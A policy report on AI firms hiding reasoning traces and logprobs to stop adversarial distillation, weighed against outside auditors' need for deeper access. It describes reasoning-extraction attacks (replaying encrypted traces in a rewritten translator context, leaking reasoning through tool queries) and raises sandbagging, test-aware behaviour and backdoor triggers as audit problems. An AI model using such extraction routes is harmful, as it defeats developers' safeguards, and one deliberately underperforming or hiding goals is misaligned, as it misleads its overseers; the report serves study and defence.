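# Anti-distillation secrecy and external auditors' access to AI models

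## What AI companies withhold and what outside auditors ask to see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable language models on their own servers and sell access to them over the internet. They withhold most of the information about how a model produces its answers, including the reasoning it writes out before answering, the probabilities behind each token (a word or piece of a word) and the numbers inside the model. They also say little about how they built it. They do this partly because a competitor could use this material to train a copy.

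External auditors want some of the same material. These people and organisations assess whether a company's models are dangerous or whether its safety practices work, and they include the research groups METR and Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors should see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and should interview staff, all in proportion to what the audit sets out to establish. It also accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety-relevant details from the public.

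### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted small, cheap models that performed nearly as well as large ones, and developers still distill their own models for that purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes such authorized uses from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Adversarial distillation is training on the outputs of a company's model without permission, often through covert access and in breach of the company's terms of use.

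How much a student model learns from each question depends on what the teacher model's owner releases. Before each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. Ordinary text shows only the token drawn, but the probabilities of the others are informative too. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier that, given a picture of a BMW, assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two reveals something about how the model generalizes.

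A small example shows the difference for text. Suppose a sentence begins "Take the tablet with", and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push from one sampled "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| water | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| milk | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the push that one training step applies to the student's score for each token. The push equals the target minus the student's current probability. Training on the teacher's full probabilities correctly raises "food" and "water" and lowers "milk". Training on a single sampled "food" also lowers "water", although the teacher rates it more than twice as likely as the student does. These errors cancel out over many samples, but the copier has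 to pay for the samples. Someone who asks the same question 100 times will see "water" about 25 times, give or take four. An interface that returns logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities, gives the exact figures in one reply.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For distillation from full probabilities, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution *q* and the student's distribution *p*:

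$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In the example this comes to 0.236 + 0.229 − 0.104 = 0.361, and it reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. For a single sampled "food", the loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.693, and contains no information about "water" or "milk". When the trainer also knows the right answers, both can go into the loss, as in *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020):

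$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\tau^{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary penalty for missing the right answer, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The software divides all scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. A confident teacher model may give a wrong option a probability of one in a million, which is too small to affect training. A higher temperature raises such probabilities enough to matter. The factor τ² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

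Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers tuned one number in the network on the test set itself. It could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. A model's probabilities can therefore reveal what it learned about cases that the person copying it never asked about.

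Adversarial distillers mostly have only text to work with. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their success depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

### What the companies withhold, from least to most revealing

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a task, before its final answer. It gives a copier a worked solution rather than just an answer. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target and describes copiers who train their own models on collected sets of prompts, answers and traces. Auditors read traces to find out why a model behaved as it did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that traces help to distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit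 on ability. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But traces are imperfect evidence. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that its researchers had found that models very often act on factors their traces leave out.

Logprobs give a copier the richer training target described in the example above. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can also use them to infer a model's size and parts of its architecture. Auditors can use logprobs to measure a model's behavior more precisely. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening its reply with "Sure" when someone asks for help with a weapon, an auditor who can only sample text needs about 1,000 attempts to see it happen once, while an auditor with full logprobs can read the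 probability immediately. Companies do not withhold logprobs everywhere. OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, part of its developer documentation, includes an option to return them for the text of an answer, though OpenAI offers the reasoning only in encrypted form.

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute while it processes a text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who distil their own models sometimes train the student on activations as well as outputs. A copier could do the same. An auditor can search activations for patterns that correspond to honesty or lying, or alter them to bring out behaviour that prompts alone fail to trigger. Charnock and colleagues consider access to activations riskier than access to logprobs, because someone with activations and gradients (which show how the output would change if an internal number changed) might reconstruct parts of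 the model.

Architecture and training details are harder to rank because they are knowledge about the model, not a product of running it. They include how the network is designed, how its training data was chosen and filtered, and how it was trained for safety. A rival could use these details to skip expensive experiments, and an auditor could use them to decide what to test. For example, if a noticeable share of the training data covers work with dangerous pathogens, or if such material got past the filters, the model probably needs closer testing in biology.

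The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them doesn't need to distil the model, since they can run it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Auditors can also use retraining to reveal dangerous abilities that don't appear in the model's normal behaviour. They can often retrain a model without holding its weights. Under structured access, the company lets outsiders run defined kinds of analysis while keeping the model on its own servers.

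### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers sort auditors' access to AI models into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate material, such as traces or log probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can see the model's internals or run analyses on them.

Authors draw the lines between access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put raw traces in the black-box group, along with versions of a model that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They allow some viewing of activations at the grey-box level and reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to change the model's internal states. In a discussion of secrecy, traces fit better in the grey-box group, because the largest companies do not give them to ordinary customers. How much each level helps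 an auditor has to be measured, but auditors also ask for more than deeper access. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time to test it as separate requests, and argue that neither can replace access to the model itself.

### One question, three views

Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for software developers as of November 2026, gives the example of a customer asking the model Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The customer receives the answer, 21, with a short explanation. On the newest models, the part of the reply meant for reasoning is empty by default. Customers who ask for it get a summary, in which a different model shortens and rewrites the reasoning trace. The reply also contains the full trace, encrypted so that the customer cannot read it. The customer's software sends the encrypted trace back with the next request so that Claude can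 continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic charges for every token of the trace, whether or not it shows a summary.

A copier sees exactly what the customer sees, but sends thousands of such problems, often from disguised accounts, and saves the questions, answers and summaries as training data. The copier may also ask Claude to write out its private reasoning as part of the answer. On several recent models, Anthropic may refuse such a request, and it labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

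An auditor with grey-box access reads the full trace and the logprobs, which reveal little when the model answers an easy problem correctly. But suppose the model had answered 7, which is a common divisor of the two numbers but not the greatest. The customer and the copier would see an ordinary mistake. The auditor might find a slip in the long division, or might find that the model reached 21 and then answered 7 to score badly on a test. In the second case, the model is more capable than its results suggest, and every other result from the same test is in doubt.

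The auditor in this example needs the same material that the copier lacks. A trace that exposes deliberate underperformance is also a worked solution to train on, and the logprobs that let an auditor measure a rare behaviour are the kind of targets that Hinton and colleagues used to train their student model. Hiding this material from everyone deprives auditors of evidence, but publishing it helps copiers, which has worried companies more since the large distillation campaigns alleged in 2026. Most proposals for resolving the conflict therefore concern who gets the material and under what conditions.

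### How hidden reasoning became normal

OpenAI set the pattern on 12 September 2024, when it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI argued that traces are useful for monitoring only if the model can write them freely, so it could not train them to comply with its policies. Because this left the traces unpolished and possibly objectionable, OpenAI did not want to show them to users. It named user experience and competitive advantage among its other considerations and conceded that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the software developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on its work, and objected to paying for reasoning that customers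 could not inspect.

Anthropic at first let users see the raw reasoning trace when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Users could then check answers more easily, and researchers could compare what the model wrote in private with what it told the user. Anthropic also worried that visible traces might help people get around the model's safeguards and, more speculatively, that a model might conceal some of its reasoning if it learned in training that others would read it. It encrypted passages on topics such as weapons and called the visible trace a research preview.

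Within a few months, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI. *Introducing Claude 4* announced that a smaller model would condense long reasoning traces. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 5% of traces, and it invited customers who needed the raw text to contact its sales team. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, its developer workbench, having already removed them from its API. Developers complained that they could no longer debug their software. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied in the forum thread *Massive Regression* that very few users of the consumer app read the traces, and that summaries made for a better product there. He also accepted that raw traces might one day become a "critical requirement". The reply did not mention copying, but the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati pointed out in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini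 transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that rivals can use raw traces for distillation.

Encryption of reasoning spread in the same period, partly because a model that uses tools over several requests works better if it can pick up its earlier reasoning, and some customers do not allow OpenAI to store their data. OpenAI introduced encrypted reasoning items for these customers in *New tools and features in the Responses API*. The customers store the encrypted reasoning and send it back with later requests, but cannot read it. Google added a similar feature called thought signatures.

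The companies have since explained the practice mainly in terms of safety. OpenAI states in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows reasoning only as summaries "for safety". Yet it provides the raw traces of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, while ruling out the same for its hosted models "for the time being" in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Anthropic no longer offers any display setting that returns the raw trace, and says this is to prevent misuse. Customers may have to verify their organisation before they can get even summaries for OpenAI's latest models, according to its 2026 developer guide *Reasoning models*.

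## The case for withholding: copied models may lack safeguards

The safety argument for hiding a model's reasoning has four premises: copying a model's outputs transfers its abilities but not its safeguards; reasoning traces and logprobs make copying easier; withholding them reduces copying; and each exception, even one made for a good purpose, gives copiers another way to get this material. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum make broadly this argument, while Google and the US security agencies focus more on theft and national advantage.

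The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) gives the most concrete version of the first premise. It warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of the safety training of the models they copy. Some safeguards are trained into a model, which learns to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, for example. Others surround it, such as software that screens prompts and answers, and staff who close abusive accounts. A copier who collects a million solved programming problems collects hardly any refusals for the new model to learn from, and the screening software stays on the original company's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copied models as "unlikely to retain those safeguards" and adds that the risk multiplies if their developers release them openly.

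Anthropic and OpenAI both tested the second premise. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 reports that the student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Traces helped, but the student trained only on summaries still fixed about seven in ten bugs. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces over summaries in coding and defensive security work. Both comparisons concern traces, and the case for hiding logprobs rests more on the mathematics of distillation, in which a student learns more per question from full probabilities than from sampled text.

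On the third premise, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new restrictions cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The copies may not be weakened to the same degree, because *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences fail once the copier trains the student model further.

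Anthropic's experience with fraudulent accounts supports the fourth premise. People most often set up these accounts through its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and start-ups. Companies usually create such arrangements to help users they want, and they want auditors as users too. But a company knows its auditors by name, while any number of strangers can apply to a start-up programme.

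### Safety, national security and commerce

The safety reason for withholding is that anyone could misuse a copied model that lacks safeguards. Anthropic names biology and cybersecurity as areas where such a model could cause significant harm. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, also addresses cyber safety in a section on exact reasoning traces. This reason would apply equally to a careless American copier and a careless Chinese one.

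The national-security reason for withholding depends on who owns the copy. Anthropic argues that foreign laboratories could feed copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips because a laboratory can extract abilities it would otherwise need those chips to develop. The fullest statement of this view is *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS points to a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, which has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek's AI. It also fears that copies of the strongest American models would speed up the work of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking groups that have broken into US infrastructure and telecommunications networks.

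Perfect safeguards in the copies would not remove this concern. A model's refusal to write malware does little to stop a state that holds its weights and can retrain it. CNAS builds the concern into its definition of adversarial distillation, which covers only distillation on behalf of a foreign adversary. The Frontier Model Forum's definition depends on permission instead. The difference matters for cases such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which distilled from OpenAI's models. CNAS's definition does not cover that case. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls distillation an industry-standard technique and its use on closed models a longstanding grey area.

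Distillation lets a rival approach the frontier for a fraction of the original cost. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The Decoder reported that Google called a campaign against its Gemini model intellectual property theft. The companies' legal complaint is narrower than theft. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as a breach of contract, specifically of their terms of service.

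Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose paid traffic runs to trillions of tokens. This may not show a sincere concern for safety, because a company that cared only about profit would turn the same customers away. CNAS observes that helping a competitor costs a developer more than it earns from the competitor's usage.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing reasoning traces around the release of its R1 model in early 2025, as Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The accusations of 2026 were much more detailed. In the same February memo, OpenAI described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees. According to Just Security, these employees had written code to access American models. Google reported a single campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract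 reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

Anthropic followed on 23 February by describing three campaigns, which together involved over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
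| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible reasoning trace to train on, whether or not it matches Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

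CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. CNAS concludes that the exchanges would provide orders of magnitude more data even if the three companies had split them. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. The comparison therefore holds for MiniMax and Moonshot, but DeepSeek's documented share is smaller than the R1 dataset.

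By April, the US government was making the accusation officially. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, science adviser Michael Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

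The agencies also said which models were trained on data from which sources, for instance that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. But they say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a month later. Either the dates or the list must be imprecise, which is a reason for caution about the other attributions.

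The reported numbers grew again on 10 September, the day after China rejected the advisory, with the distillation chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Some copiers also got Claude's answers indirectly, by buying other people's transcripts from resellers or silently passing their own customers' requests to Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude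 Distillation Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller but more inventive campaign. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out in plain text, which got around the encryption without breaking it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the chronology. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so hardly any account would have stood out. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August, and OpenAI says that other developers' models share it.

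### How strong the attributions are, and what China replied

CNAS sorts the signs of a distillation campaign into four groups: what the prompts contain, who holds and pays for the account, where the traffic comes from, and how the account is used over time. A developer sees nearly all of this for customers who use its own service. But when a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. CNAS infers that developers have probably missed much of the distillation activity.

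Anthropic's February account offers the most support. Anthropic cites several kinds of clue, some of which lead to individual employees, and says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI's account offers much less. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and leaves open whether the rest is connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". In both cases, the public has to rely on a company's description of records that only it and its partners hold, and the company competes with the firms it accuses.

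China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself. They object to disguised accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry denied in general terms. CyberScoop asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation, but Johnson's article contains no reply from the company.

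### How the deployed defences work

The simplest defence is to show customers a summary instead of the reasoning trace, but this leaves a gap because the encrypted trace is still sent to the customer's computer and back. A copier can ask Claude for a greatest common divisor, then return the encrypted trace with the earlier part of the conversation rewritten so that Claude appears to be a translator with notes to translate. Anthropic's server decrypts the trace so that Claude can continue, and Claude may then print its reasoning in another language. Сизов reports a real prompt that asked for the contents of Claude's working memory in Japanese, written only in the phonetic script katakana.

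Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company closed this route. When a customer returns an encrypted trace, the server checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the available tools and the earlier messages match those in the request that produced the trace. If any have changed, the customer gets an error, or can choose to have the trace removed so that Claude answers without it. On several models, a trace also works only for the account that created it or for a linked account, so a copier cannot easily carry harvested traces to a new account after a ban. Older Claude models, which have weaker safeguards, can no longer read traces from newer ones.

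Anthropic first applied the check to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all accounts. Many honest developers shorten long conversations to save space or change the available tools midway, and some must now rework their software because of the check. OpenAI has a similar rule, but its system drops the reasoning automatically when someone edits an earlier message. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

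These checks don't stop a copier who asks the model to reveal its reasoning, so the companies also use classifiers, separate programs that look for such attempts. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning or to write it between special tags. It wrongly stops fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. OpenAI's classifiers also scan what a model sends to outside tools. Without that check, a copier could tell the model to put its private reasoning in a web search query, which the copier's own software would record.

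Other classifiers look for patterns across many accounts, because a single prompt often doesn't reveal distillation. Anthropic's example is a request to act as an expert data analyst and support each conclusion with complete and transparent reasoning. An ordinary customer might write that, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list of distillation techniques also has harmless uses, including asking a model to explain how it graded an answer. Safety evaluations can also look much like distillation, since they often send thousands of similar prompts.

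Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September 2026, it resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Identity checks are meant to keep copiers out. Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it has tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that copiers favoured. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with the traffic of a whole company. When these checks fail, the companies ban accounts. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands, some within two hours of an attack. But in the campaigns it described in February, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, as Just Security notes, and one proxy service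 ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Copiers spread their requests over several companies, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic shares technical clues with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI passed details of the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum. CNAS says privacy promises and legal limits still keep the companies from exchanging live data.

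The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. These altered answers could mislead an auditor whose test traffic resembles a distillation campaign, unless the company knows who the auditor is and exempts the account.

### Does distillation explain the missing safeguards?

The best current test of the first premise is GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.AI). The US agencies say that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output by mid-2026, and Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. In work for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple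 techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a separate evaluation of the model's cyber abilities. Fasano and colleagues quote it as ranking the model first among those with downloadable weights. The ranking supports the claim that the abilities are real, but the figures on weak safeguards come from Anthropic, a competitor.

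Those figures show that a dangerous model has poor safeguards, but not that distillation is the cause. GLM-5.3 differs from Claude in at least two other ways: a different company decided how much safety work to do, and anyone can download the weights and run the model without outside screening. To isolate distillation's effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with copied data and once without, give both versions the same safety training, and compare how easily each version's safeguards can be bypassed. CNAS estimates that a full-scale comparison of this kind, measuring gains in ability, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller version could still test whether safeguards are harder to add to a distilled model.

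The limited evidence suggests that whether a copied model has safeguards depends on its developer's choices. Distillation doesn't prevent a developer from giving the student model safety training afterwards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add the restrictions it wanted.

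Zhipu knew what GLM-5.3 could do and advertised it. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's statement that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool is useful to defenders as well as attackers. But Zhipu had measured the skill carefully and could have put stronger safeguards around it.

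A weaker version of the first premise still holds. Distillation may not strip safeguards from a model, but it can help developers who will not add their own safeguards reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Anthropic's wording has shifted toward this version. In February it predicted that copies would not retain safeguards. In October it complained about the developers' behavior, saying that companies had "released" such models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

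On this version of the argument, the value of secrecy depends on how long it delays copying. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. GLM-5.3 came out within five months. If hiding traces adds even a few months to such a lead, defenders can repair more software before attackers catch up. This is a strong reason not to publish traces where any developer can train on them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who trains no models and can keep them secure.

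## The case for deeper and wider outside access

People who want more outside scrutiny of AI models ask for both deeper and wider access, often without distinguishing the two. Deeper access gives an auditor more material about a model, such as its activations or training records. Wider access lets more people test the model, including researchers the company has not chosen. A company could grant either without the other, for example by opening a model's internals to one auditor under contract, or by promising not to ban honest testers while showing them only what it shows its customers.

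### Why black-box tests fall short

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and much of the later work on auditing builds on that paper. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models mainly prompted the models and studied their answers. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits cannot support strong claims about safety, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

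An auditor who tests a model with random prompts can miss rare failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. That bound doesn't apply to unusual prompts. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it reads four particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take almost 200,000 years.

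White-box access allows a more directed search. The auditor picks an output that the model should never produce and uses gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would make it more likely. Software then tries the most promising word swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Auditors can also alter the model's internal numbers directly, which may expose faults that their own prompts would be unlikely to trigger. Auditors without internal access can get some of the same benefit by running the search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

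Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users, but if the answers match, the auditor can report only that the examples tried showed no difference. With access to activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If it fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The classifier might also fail because it is too simple to find information that the model uses, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

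Auditors also need some information from outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. For instance, an auditor who knows that the training data came from an unrepresentative group of people can look for biases that group might have passed on.

Google argued the opposite in 2021 when it lobbied the European Union over its AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more moderately that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because black-box results reflect how the system behaves in use, the same methods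 work on any kind of model, and this access carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, which depends on what they are trying to find out.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for audits of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
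|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, raw traces, versions without refusal training, control over safety filters | Outline of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Logprobs, sampling settings, filter responses, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Tool configurations, detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
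| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards goals the auditor defines, direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the audit |

Charnock and colleagues take the figure of 20 business days from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Audits have often been shorter. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 feasible for leading companies, which have offered fine-tuning, logprobs and control over sampling before. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 came from open models. They relied on public information and may have missed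 confidential arrangements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence readers can place in the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also give cost estimates for the levels, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
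| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

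Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and think the leading companies should soon aim for AAL-2. They considered the top two levels infeasible in January 2026. Levels with the same number are not equivalent across the two scales, since AAL-1 already includes the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, while Charnock and colleagues do not include logprobs until AL2.

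The assurance levels cover the whole company because auditors can judge one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer may have strong controls on its public model while its staff use an internal version with broader permissions. It may also relax a filter the week after the audit, or leave its stored weights poorly protected even though the service its customers use is secure.

### What different audit questions require

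To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor needs to see the best it can do. Black-box access to a version that does not refuse, with the filters turned off, gives a first answer, but fine-tuning the model on relevant problems gives stronger evidence. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, it probably lacks the ability, whereas a refusal from the ordinary version shows very little about what the model can do.

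Hidden goals are harder to test for, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in tests. More tests of the same kind would not resolve it. Charnock and colleagues suggest examining full transcripts of the company's internal tests and searching activations for patterns linked to honesty and lying. Both fall under AL3.

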